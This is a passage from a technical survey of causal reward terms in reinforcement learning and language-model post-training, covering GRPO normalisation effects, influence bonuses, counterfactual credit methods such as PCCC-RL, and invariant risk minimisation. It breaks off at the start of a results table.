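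Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies, which is useful only if the outcome reward already ranks policies correctly. If two traces tie for the highest outcome reward, shaping leaves both optimal, and if the outcome reward favours a spurious rule, shaping preserves that mistake. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for learners that store a value for each action, shaping has the same effect as starting from different initial values, so it can change the speed of learning but not the goal. In GRPO, potential-based shaping of a response's total reward has no effect, because subtracting the group mean removes the constant that all the responses share.

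### Potentials from confounded records

Causal knowledge can still help a learner reach the right policy sooner. The ideal shaping potential is the value of each state under the best policy, and designers often estimate it from records of earlier agents. If those agents could see something the learner cannot, the estimate is confounded.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, illustrate this with a walking robot that takes small or big steps. When it is unstable, the step size it needs varies at random. A competent demonstrator can sense the required size and always matches it, an incompetent one always does the opposite, and the learner cannot sense it at all. A lower bound would also be possible, but Li and colleagues use an upper bound on what the learner could achieve:

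$$\overline{V}_h(s) = \max_x \Big[P(x \mid s)\big(\tilde R(s,x) + \mathbb{E}[\overline{V}_{h+1}(s')]\big) + P(\neg x \mid s)\big(b + \max_{s'} \overline{V}_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big]$$

When the demonstrator chose action $x$, the records give the average reward $\tilde R$ and what came next. When it chose something else, perhaps for a hidden reason, the result of $x$ is unknown, so the upper bound uses the highest possible reward $b$ and the best possible next state. For a single step, if the demonstrator chose $x$ 80% of the time with an average reward of 0.5, and the highest possible reward is 1, the bound is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$. If several sets of records each give a bound, the smallest one for each state is also valid.

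| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimal values | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Competent demonstrator's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Incompetent demonstrator's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Causal bound from both sets | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The naive estimates would either not encourage the robot to steady itself or penalise it heavily for doing so. The causal bound is far too high in absolute terms, but the difference between its values is correct, and only that difference affects the bonus. This is partly luck, because two valid upper bounds can differ by the wrong amount.

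Li and colleagues also tested the method in small grid worlds where demonstrators could feel the wind but the learner could not. One demonstrator crossed a risky route beside lava only when the air was still, so the route looked safe in the records. Potentials taken directly from those records slowed learning, while with the causal bound the learner found the safe route efficiently. In a world with no lava and wind that blew equally from every direction, the causal bound did no better than the other potentials.

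Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extended the idea to simulated robots, using neural networks and several approximations that give up the guarantee of an upper bound. They created 18 confounded tasks by hiding sensor readings from the learner. The median score relative to the same learner without shaping was 1.09 with the causal potentials and 0.85 with potentials from a standard offline method. Shaping raised the score of a one-legged hopper that could not sense its thigh angle from 1,450 to 2,762, although scores varied widely between runs. With all its joint and torso angles hidden, the hopper scored about 305 with or without shaping, and on one task with a four-legged robot shaping lowered the average score. Juliani and colleagues avoided PPO because it normally computes advantages from returns over many steps,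 in which the intermediate shaping terms cancel.

### Why the causal weight can cancel in GRPO

An ordinary causal reward does survive GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. The trouble comes from the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, so that response $i$ earns $r_i = 1 + \lambda C_i$. The group mean is $1 + \lambda \bar C$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda \sigma_C$, so

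$$A_i = \frac{(1 + \lambda C_i) - (1 + \lambda \bar C)}{\lambda\, \sigma_C} = \frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

and $\lambda$ has disappeared. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for any positive $\lambda$. If every answer is wrong the result is the same, and training then pushes at full strength towards wrong answers with high causal scores. In practice the cancellation is approximate, because implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator.

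In mixed groups, $\lambda$ still controls how strongly the causal score affects the advantages. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and a group has two right answers that score 0.2 and 0.8, and two wrong ones that score 0.4 and 0.6. The right answers get advantages of 0.94 and 1.06, a gap of 0.12. In a unanimous group, the gap between scores of 0.2 and 0.8 was 2.68, about 22 times as large. A small $\lambda$ therefore limits the causal term in mixed groups but lets it dominate in unanimous ones, and the share of prompts with unanimous groups changes as the model improves. A Lagrange multiplier added to the reward has the same problem, since raising it has no effect in unanimous groups.

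The division also magnifies noise. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 give the same four advantages as before. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies training language models to make recommendations, using rewards averaged over up to 40 people per prompt. It reports that a single person's vote could get the same advantage as a unanimous vote. One run diverged, with the KL divergence from the reference model rising from 0.6 to 47, though a similar set-up with a length control trained normally. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free. Causal scores tend to be dense and noisy, since most are estimates from a few interventions or from a judge.

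Gwak and Ritter (2026) encountered the effect with non-causal scores in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer and adding a bonus of at most 0.05 based on how the model's uncertainty varied along the response. They note that $\lambda$ approximately cancels in unanimous groups, and that their comparisons do not fully separate the value of the bonus from the effect of giving those groups any variation in reward. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% with no bonus, 26.0% with random scores and 27.6% with their best score, but the confidence intervals for the best score's advantage over each alternative included zero. Any experiment that adds a causal score to GRPO needs the same random-score control.

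A KL penalty changes the picture in a way that depends on where the trainer puts it. If the trainer adds it to the loss, as *DeepSeekMath* does, the advantages stay as they were. On unanimous prompts $\beta$ alone then sets the balance between the causal score and staying close to the reference model. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, a response with log-ratio $k_i = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has

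$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(C_i - \bar C) - \beta(k_i - \bar k)}{\mathrm{std}(\lambda C - \beta k)}$$

and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ matters. Suppose the four responses with scores 0.2 to 0.8 have log-ratios of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $\beta = 0.04$. Each step up in score then gains $0.2\lambda$ and costs 0.04. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the advantages are the same as without the penalty, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ they reverse, and training favours the response with the lowest causal score.

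The simplest fix is to omit the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies how the standard deviation is handled as the main difference between GRPO and two popular variants. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a unanimous group with $\lambda = 0.1$ gets advantages of −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, which removes the causal term from those prompts. But omitting the division may leave the signal too weak. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. With the division, 76% of outputs had the right format, and without it none did.

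Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately within the group before applying the weights. In a unanimous group the correctness part is then zero and the causal part is $\lambda$ times the four advantages above, so the weight has an effect again. In their experiment this raised correct formatting to 81%. With a causal score, however, it also scales up small, noisy differences in every group, including mixed groups where the outcome reward would otherwise have outweighed them.

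### Adding, gating and ranking

Instead of adding the two scores, a designer can give the causal reward only for correct answers, or rank the responses in each group by correctness, with ties broken by causal score, and base the reward on rank. The table applies these rules to four responses, with $\lambda = 1.5$.

| Response | Added | Paid only if correct | Rank (4 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, $C = 0.8$ | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4 |
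| Right, $C = 0.1$ | 1.15 | 1.15 | 3 |
| Wrong, $C = 0.9$ | 1.35 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong, $C = 0.2$ | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

The best evidence for giving an auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct comes from work on response length. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct mathematics and for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length target was easier to meet. In a related run on a smaller model, training maximised the length reward within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. Giving the length reward only when the answer was right raised accuracy on AIME problems from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO, and from 53.1% to 57.7% with separate normalisation, but it also led to more overlong responses. A causal score may well be easier to improve than correctness too, for instance if a model can raise it by changing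 the style of its traces.

Gating gives no signal on problems that the model always gets wrong, where sound reasoning might be most useful. It also leaves the cancellation in place when every answer is right. It reduces the trade-off between approaches but does not remove it. With the 60% and 50% approaches from earlier, the less accurate one now earns more reward on average when $\lambda$ is above 0.26, instead of 0.125.

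Ranking protects training from badly scaled scores and outliers, but it discards the size of the differences, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 0.6. Later sections describe CRoS, which uses a rank-based reward, and a method that combines scores with a power mean, which lets a low score on one criterion pull down the combined score.

### Group Causal Policy Optimization

*Group Causal Policy Optimization for Post-Training Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both a reward adjustment and a regulariser. It starts from the fact that GRPO treats the responses in a group as unrelated. If the model reads all of them and writes an integrated answer, that answer is a common effect of the responses, which causal theory calls a collider. Responses that were independent given the question become dependent once the integrated answer is known. For example, one response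 may supply a step that another lacks.

The method, GCPO, builds a reference point from the model's internal representations of the responses and of further answers that it writes after reading them. It then multiplies each GRPO advantage by a factor that depends on how close the response is to that reference:

$$B_i = A_i \cdot \alpha \cos(z_i, z_i^{\text{ref}})$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation of response $i$, and $\alpha = 2$. A second KL penalty, with weight $\kappa = 0.06$, pulls the policy's token probabilities towards a reference built in a similar way. That reference adds and subtracts probabilities, so it may not be a valid probability distribution.

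Multiplying avoids the cancellation problem. When all rewards in a group are equal, $A_i$ is zero and so is $B_i$, which leaves only the KL penalties to act on that prompt. But multiplying also punishes a wrong answer more when it fits the reference better. With an advantage of −1, a response with cosine 0.9 gets −1.8 and one with cosine 0.5 gets −1.0. A negative cosine would turn a right answer's advantage negative.

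| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | Base model | GRPO | GCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 |

GCPO also beat the other methods that Gu and colleagues tried, by 0.5 to 0.8 points on average. On the first model, accuracy fell to 55.4% without the advantage factor and 55.6% without the extra KL penalty, so each part seems to contribute. The gains are consistent but small, and the procedure, taken literally, requires about $n^3$ further samples for a group of $n$ responses, or over 500 for a group of eight.

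The causal graph in GCPO describes how a group of responses feeds into a combined answer, so it does not relate to any of the three senses of causal coherence. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy, and their results are reasonable evidence that comparing responses improves it. A model trained this way could still learn that red shelves cause dropped packages, especially if all its sampled responses agree on this.

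## Rewarding actions for the effects they cause

Unlike GCPO, an older line of research bases rewards on the effects of an agent's actions. Early versions rewarded robots and game-playing agents for being able to affect their surroundings. Recent versions reward language agents according to how much a particular decision changed the final score. The distinction matters because an agent can easily have a large effect without helping with the task.

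### Bonuses for influence

A robot arm that starts out moving at random seldom touches the object it should lift, so it learns very little about lifting. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a bonus for reaching situations where the arm's actions can affect the object. Their score is the conditional mutual information between the action and the object's next state:

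$$C(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s'_j \mid s, a)\ \|\ P(s'_j \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s'_j$ is the next state of object $j$, and $\pi$ picks actions uniformly at random. The KL divergence measures how much the forecast for the object after one action differs from the forecast averaged over all actions. If the action makes no difference, the two forecasts match and the score is zero. The agent's total reward is the task reward plus $\lambda C(s)$.

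Suppose the warehouse robot has two actions, push and wait.

| Package | Chance it moves if pushed | Chance it moves if the robot waits | Influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Out of reach | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Out of reach, on a shaking shelf | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, the averaged forecast is 0.5, and each action's forecast differs from it by 0.53 bits. The package on the shaking shelf is the least predictable of the three, but the robot has no influence over it. Seitzer and colleagues estimate the forecasts with a neural network and 64 sampled actions. On a simulated pick-and-place task, their score detected moments of influence with an average precision of 0.96, compared with 0.73 for a score based on unpredictability and 0.77 for contact information from the simulator.

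With the bonus as its only reward, the simulated arm learned to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. When the bonus was added to the task reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster. Seitzer and colleagues then combined the bonus with two other uses of the score, choosing exploratory actions with large effects and replaying episodes with more influence. With all three, the arm reached 95% success in 3,000 episodes.

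The bonus depends on the agent's situation, not on the action it takes. A robot that stands next to a package and moves its arm away still gets the full bonus, because a different action would have moved the package. The bonus therefore encourages the agent to go where it can have an effect, but favours no particular action once it is there.

The bonus can also keep the agent too long in states that earn it. It isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the bonus has weight $\lambda = 0.2$ and a delivery is worth 1. A robot that picks up a package and delivers it in 5 steps earns about $1 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.53 = 1.53$, while one that hovers beside the package for 50 steps earns about $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.53 = 5.3$. Seitzer and colleagues likewise found that too high a weight makes the bonus dominate the task reward.

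A bonus for influence can also reward influence over irrelevant things. Suppose the warehouse has a television with 100 channels and a button that switches to a random one. The robot's influence over the picture is about 0.96 bits, nearly twice its influence over a package within reach, so the bonus would reward the robot for staying beside the button. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying which object matters, but this works only if the designer knows that in advance.

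*Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Le and Venkatesh, 2024) rewards influence on completing the task instead. The method uses an attention mechanism to pick out crucial steps from past episodes, connects them in a causal graph, and gives a bonus for the ones with more influence on success. Nguyen et al. report better performance in grid worlds, 2D games and robot tasks, including "Noisy-TV" environments, which contain a source of endless random novelty. The agent may need to succeed a few times before the method can learn anything, which is a disadvantage when success is rare.

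### Influence over other agents

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar bonus to influence between agents. Agent $k$ earns

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\ \|\ p(a^j \mid s^j)\big)$$

where $p(a^j \mid s^j)$ averages agent $j$'s behaviour over the actions that $k$ might have taken. Unlike the robot-arm bonus, this one scores the action that the agent actually took.

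This reward makes unusual actions valuable. Suppose a second robot goes left with probability 0.9 if the first robot moves and 0.1 if the first stays still. If the first robot moves half the time, either action earns it 0.53 bits. If it moves only a tenth of the time, moving earns 1.79 bits and staying still earns 0.04.

In *Cleanup*, a game in which apples grow only if players clean a river, one agent trained with the influence bonus stayed still except when it was going after an apple. When it moved, a nearby agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and it changed its plans. Groups with the bonus earned significantly more in total than groups without it, both in *Cleanup* and in *Harvest*, a game in which players share a limited supply of apples. In *Harvest*, the agents without the bonus learned almost nothing useful.

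Jaques and colleagues caution that an agent may influence others uncooperatively. Blocking a corridor changes other agents' plans as effectively as pointing out an apple. They argue that rewarding only influence through messages avoids this problem, because a listener that trains on its own reward is free to ignore messages that don't help it. In *Cleanup*, the best setting trained the message policy on influence alone. The argument is reasonable for reports about apples but fails for threats. A listener benefits from heeding "move or I will block you" only because the speaker has made the listener's situation worse. A later section covers objectives that forbid some kinds of influence over people.

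*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the two approaches by measuring how much one agent's action affects another agent's next state, using uniformly random actions as the intervention. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses the robot-arm score to create more training data, which avoids an agent pursuing the bonus.

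### Exploring the actions that affect reward

Researchers can also use causal scores to direct an agent's randomness. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control, adds the policy's entropy to the reward so that the agent keeps trying varied actions. Ordinary entropy treats every dimension of an action alike, even if only one of a robot's twenty joints currently matters. *ACE* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimates each dimension's causal effect on reward and gives more weight to randomness in the dimensions with larger effects. It reports a substantial advantage over standard methods on 29 control tasks. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar weights but replaces plain entropy with a term related to empowerment, the greatest influence an agent could have from a given state.

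These methods count only effects on reward, so a television would get no weight unless it affected the task. But if an early estimate wrongly gives a joint no weight, the agent explores that joint less and may never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

Feng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Tuning of VLM Agents via Counterfactual Soft Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to vision-language models that operate phones, play card games or carry out household tasks in simulation. Such a model writes a passage of text, and a program extracts an executable action from it. Most of the text makes no difference to that program. Feng and colleagues weight the entropy of each token $y^i$ by

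$$B^i = \big|P(a \mid y) - P(a \mid y \text{ with } y^i \text{ blanked out})\big|$$

where a separate model estimates the probability of the action. Fewer than 10% of the tokens turned out to be critical. The method improved on existing training by an average of 12.3% in phone control, 9.3% in card games and 16.7% in household tasks. However, the formula keeps all the later tokens fixed when it blanks one out. If a sentence of reasoning leads the model to write "click" instead of "type", the sentence gets almost no weight, because its effect runs through a later token. So the method mostly encourages exploration in the final choice of action and not in the reasoning behind it.

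Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, use the phrase "causal entropy" for something different. Their method, DoSAC, is intended for settings where a hidden confounder affects both the agent's states and its actions. It adds an auxiliary reward for the policy's randomness under an intervention on the state, $H(a \mid do(s))$, so the reward depends on how varied the agent's actions are and not on what they cause. To calculate the policy under that intervention, Vo and colleagues apply the back-door adjustment, with the previous state and action as the adjustment variables $z$:

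$$\pi(a \mid do(s)) = \sum_z p(a \mid s, z)\, p(z)$$

The sampling algorithm, however, infers $z$ from the current state, so it draws from $p(z \mid s)$ instead of $p(z)$. But $\sum_z p(a \mid s, z)\, p(z \mid s)$ is the ordinary policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the adjustment has no effect if both of the method's networks are accurate.

DoSAC nonetheless performed well. Vo and colleagues trained simulated robots with random noise added to their actions, then tested them without it. On a humanoid robot, DoSAC scored 2,361, compared with 1,218 for ACE and 1,079 for SAC. When the noise was also present in testing, DoSAC scored 525 and SAC scored 421. But DoSAC also beat SAC by 3,630 to 2,285 with no added noise in training or testing. Vo and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same objective when there is no confounder, so that gap must have another source, such as the different network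 design. The results are therefore weak evidence that causal entropy removes confounding.

### A language model that proposes the causal graph

The methods described so far estimate effects from an agent's own experience. A language model can provide a starting point, because its training text describes many causes and their effects. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in Crafter, a 2D game similar to Minecraft. The player sees a small part of the map and can unlock 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so knowing the game's causal structure should help. The system repeats three stages.

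In the learning stage, the language model Llama 3 8B reads a text description of what the player sees and lists causal relations. In one example, it lists tree → wood, wood → wood pickaxe, and tree → stone. The last is false, because trees don't produce stone.

In the adapting stage, the system tests the arrows by intervention. It builds a separate copy of the game with suitable objects near the agent, stops updating the policy, and has the agent take a relevant action. To test tree → wood, it places four trees around the agent, has the agent chop one, and checks whether the amount of wood changes.

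In the acting stage, a language model reads the corrected graph and proposes a goal, such as obtaining wood. The reinforcement-learning agent receives this goal as an input, and it also receives an auxiliary reward equal to the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the goal and of its current observation. Because this reward does not depend on whether the agent's actions caused the similarity, an agent with the goal of obtaining wood may earn it by standing near a tree and doing nothing. The causal graph affects the reward only through the choice of goal.

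Crafter's overall score is a geometric mean of the success rates on the 22 achievements, so neglecting the hard ones is costly.

| Method | Score after 1 million steps | Score after 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow (reinforcement learning) | 4.3 | |
| Reflexion (GPT-4 agent) | 11.7 | |
| DreamerV3 (reinforcement learning) | 14.8 | |
| PPO | 15.6 | |
| AdaRefiner (language model guides the agent) | 15.8 | 28.2 |
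| Causal-aware LLMs | 18.9 | 33.6 |

In the first 100,000 steps the causal system did no better than PPO, but after that its lead grew steadily. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow start to the agent's lack of skill. This is a general problem with using an agent to check arrows. If the agent can't yet chop a tree, the amount of wood stays the same, and the system may delete a true arrow.

### What a wrong arrow does to the reward

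The written criterion for deleting arrows has a more basic fault. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no causal relation if $P(\text{effect} \mid do(\text{cause}))$ equals $P(\text{effect} \mid \text{cause})$, but equality suggests instead that there is no confounding. In the shelf example, packages near the dock fall 70% of the time whether somebody moved the shelf there or found it there, so this test would delete the true arrow from location to falling. Packages on red shelves fall 64% of the time, but only 40% of the time if somebody painted the shelf red, so the test would keep the false arrow from colour to falling. A correct test compares two interventions, such as painting shelves red and painting them blue. The check on trees is sounder than the written criterion because wood does not appear by itself, so a before-and-after comparison is enough.

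Different errors in the graph distort the reward in different ways.

| Error | A goal that could follow | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| False arrow, tree → stone | Find a tree to get stone | The agent earns reward near trees but gets no stone |
| Missing arrow, wood → pickaxe | Make a pickaxe, with no step for wood | Only the game's own reward teaches the agent to collect wood first |
| Reversed arrow, pickaxe → wood | Make a pickaxe in order to get wood | The agent pursues a goal it cannot reach |

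The first and last errors can be worse than having no graph. Chen and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this, but not strong evidence for it. Without the adapting stage, the score fell from 18.9 to 14.7, slightly below the 14.9 for a version with no learned graph and the 15.6 for PPO. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.7, so the three lower scores are too close to rank. The drop of about four points is much clearer and suggests that an unchecked graph from this language model did not help.

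Graphs can also come from statistical tests. *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (2023) trains robots that drive around and use an arm, with a reward made up of several terms. The robot first moves at random, and the method tests which dimensions of the action affect which terms. The policy gradient for each dimension then includes only the terms it affects, which makes the gradient less noisy. A false arrow in the graph only adds back some noise, but a missing arrow is much more harmful because it removes a term the robot needs to learn from. For example, if the arrow from driving to collisions is missing, the robot can't learn from collisions to drive differently. The method assumes that effects show up within a few steps, so it is most likely to miss slow ones.

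### Paying for the difference a decision made

Even a perfect measure of influence has no sign, so it can't distinguish helping from disturbing. Suppose one robot steadies a wobbling package, raising its chance of staying on the shelf from 0.1 to 0.9, while another shoves a stable package, lowering that chance from 0.9 to 0.1. The influence is 0.53 bits in both cases. But if a robot earns 1 for each package that stays up, steadying the package is worth +0.8 compared with waiting, and shoving it is worth −0.8. This kind of score is called counterfactual credit.

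*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates such credit for language agents that answer questions by searching for evidence. The agent can search, read a passage, verify a claim or give a final answer. It scores 1 if both the answer and the set of supporting passages are right, and 0 otherwise. A typical question asks where the founder of a museum was born. One passage names the founder and another gives her birthplace, so the agent must find both. In a successful attempt, GRPO would reward pointless searches as much as useful ones.

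Their method, PCCC-RL, saves the state of the tools before each decision. To evaluate a decision, it restores that state twice. One copy runs the action that the agent chose, and the other runs a feasible alternative. The same frozen policy then finishes both attempts, and the difference between the final scores is an estimate of

$$\Delta(h, a) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, do(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a^0}\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h, do(a^0)]\big]$$

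where $h$ is the history so far, $Y$ is the final score and $a^0$ is an alternative. If searching for the founder's name leads to success 60% of the time and the alternatives lead to success 40% of the time, the search gets a credit of +0.2.

The alternative action used for comparison must depend only on what came before the decision. Suppose an agent has two actions, one scoring 1 and the other 0. If the chosen action were always compared with itself, every difference would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. Letting the alternative depend on the chosen action lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on one benchmark.

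PCCC-RL uses the credit as the advantage instead of adding it to the reward. Meng and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected policy gradient the same as under the original outcome reward. The credit therefore does not give the agent a new goal, as an influence bonus would, but only identifies more precisely which decisions served the existing one. Also adding the credit to the reward lowered accuracy by about a point.

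Replaying every decision would be expensive, so a second network predicts the credit and the method replays a random sample to correct it:

$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}(D - d)$$

Here $d$ is the prediction, $q$ is the probability of a replay, $S$ is 1 if the replay happens and 0 if not, and $D$ is the observed difference. The correction makes the estimate right on average even when the prediction is poor, but individual values can be very large. With $d = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, a replay with an observed difference of 1 gives a credit of $0.1 + 20 \times 0.9 = 18.1$. In a diagnostic test, 1% of decisions accounted for about a quarter of the training signal, and 4 of 32 deliberately stressed runs became unstable.

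Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions that require several linked facts, with eight runs per method. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly and with complete evidence.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3 | 29.5 | 48.1 |
| Outcome reward with cost limits | 51.8 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| Same access to replays, no statistical correction | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
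| C3, an earlier replay method | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| PCCC-RL | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

Both C3 and PCCC-RL clearly beat training on outcomes alone, which is good evidence for replay in general. The evidence for PCCC-RL's particular corrections is weaker. PCCC-RL leads C3 by less than a point on two benchmarks and trails it slightly on the third. With the largest computing budget on MuSiQue, replaying decisions at a uniform rate scored 39.5%, against 36.8% for PCCC-RL. When Meng and colleagues gave two methods identical data for a single update, the confidence intervals for PCCC-RL's advantage included zero.

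In a separate experiment on MuSiQue, credit mainly improved accuracy, while hard limits on unsupported claims and on attempts to read the answer key mainly reduced unsupported claims. Credit alone raised accuracy from 30.1% to 36.2% and cut unsupported claims from 17.3% to 14.1%. The limits alone raised accuracy only to 31.0% but cut unsupported claims to 9.6%. Using both raised accuracy to 36.8% and cut unsupported claims to 6.3%.

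Counterfactual credit also depends on what the agent could have done otherwise. If there are two good routes to the answer, the agent would probably have succeeded anyway, so a decision on either route gets little credit. Consistent with this, PCCC-RL beat the version without statistical correction by 5.1 points on HotpotQA questions with a single chain of evidence and by 2.8 on questions with redundant evidence. Another limitation is that a good search gets no credit if the frozen policy is too weak to use what it finds.

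The credit also depends on the final score being accurate. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels during training, accuracy on MuSiQue fell to 30.2%, and most of the method's advantage disappeared. The replays show that a search helped, but the agent does not necessarily learn why.

### The What-If-Not reward and the need to reset

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions*, use a cheaper comparison in Crafter. A copy of the game tries three alternatives to each planned action, which are waiting, doing the opposite and doing something random. The What-If-Not (WIN) reward compares the immediate rewards:

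$$r^{\text{WIN}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\psi} \sigma\big(r - \tilde r^{(\psi)}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the planned action, $\tilde r^{(\psi)}$ is the reward for alternative $\psi$, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An action that earns 1 when every alternative earns 0 gets a WIN reward of about 0.73. If the WIN reward is 0.5 or less, the language model reconsiders its action.

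Because WIN looks only one step ahead, it misses most of what PCCC-RL measures. Walking towards a distant tree earns nothing immediately, and neither do the alternatives, so the WIN reward is 0.5 and the agent has to reconsider a good step. In a game where most steps earn nothing, this would happen most of the time. The published algorithm also contains no policy update, so despite its name, the WIN reward only prompts the agent to reconsider and is not an auxiliary reward for training.

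Fu and colleagues report a Crafter score of 20.4 after a million steps and 36.1 after five million, somewhat above Causal-aware LLMs. But their agent uses a language model with 72 billion parameters, while Causal-aware LLMs uses one with 8 billion, which could easily explain the difference. Removing WIN lowered the score at a million steps to 17.8, so the extra comparisons seem to help. In their table, Achievement Distillation, which exploits the structure of the game's achievements, scored 21.8 after a million steps, more than both causal systems.

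WIN and PCCC-RL both need an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy in a game or with a fixed collection of documents, and Meng and colleagues found no mismatches in about 40,000 restorations. It is much harder with live services, because an agent can't take back an email to find out what would have happened if it had waited. Meng and colleagues suggest isolating the agent or using a reproducible emulator, but then the credit depends on how accurate the emulator is. They prove that if the emulator's sequences of events differ from the real ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, the credit can be wrong by up to $2\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the error could be as large as 0.1, half the credit for the successful search in the museum example.

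## Making policies and reward models ignore spurious features

Counterfactual credit identifies the decisions that raised the final score. If the score rewards something irrelevant, such as longer answers, better credit only makes the model learn that behaviour faster. Another family of causal terms is therefore meant to stop models from relying on spurious features. These terms assume that a causal relation should stay the same when circumstances change, while a spurious one usually varies.

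### Penalising whatever varies

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most photographed cows stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise the grass and then fail on a cow at the beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows differs between the countries, but the link between shape and cows does not. Engineers normally shuffle all their data together, which destroys this evidence that grass is a spurious feature.

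Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the sources apart as separate environments. It looks for a representation of the data for which the same final predictor is the best one in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, turns this requirement into a regulariser:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model's prediction, and $w$ is a multiplier on the predictions, fixed at 1. The gradient is non-zero if scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment.

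Suppose two warehouses are like the one in the shelf example, with colour matching location 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The dock has the same effect in both, but packages on red shelves fall 64% of the time in the first warehouse and 58% in the second, and those on blue shelves 16% and 22%. A model that predicts falls from location incurs no penalty. A model that sees only colour, and predicts the average rates of 0.61 and 0.19, has gradients of −0.0063 and +0.0063 (taking half the squared error as the loss), because scaling its predictions up would reduce the loss in the first warehouse and scaling them down would reduce it in the second. Apart from always predicting zero, this model can avoid the penalty only by predicting 0.40 for every shelf. That prediction is correct for a repainted shelf, but less accurate than the colour-based rates for the other shelves.

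A model that is also given location can work without the penalty. The penalty matters more when the causal feature is noisier than the spurious one. Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. The images were also coloured red or green, and colour predicted the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

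| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
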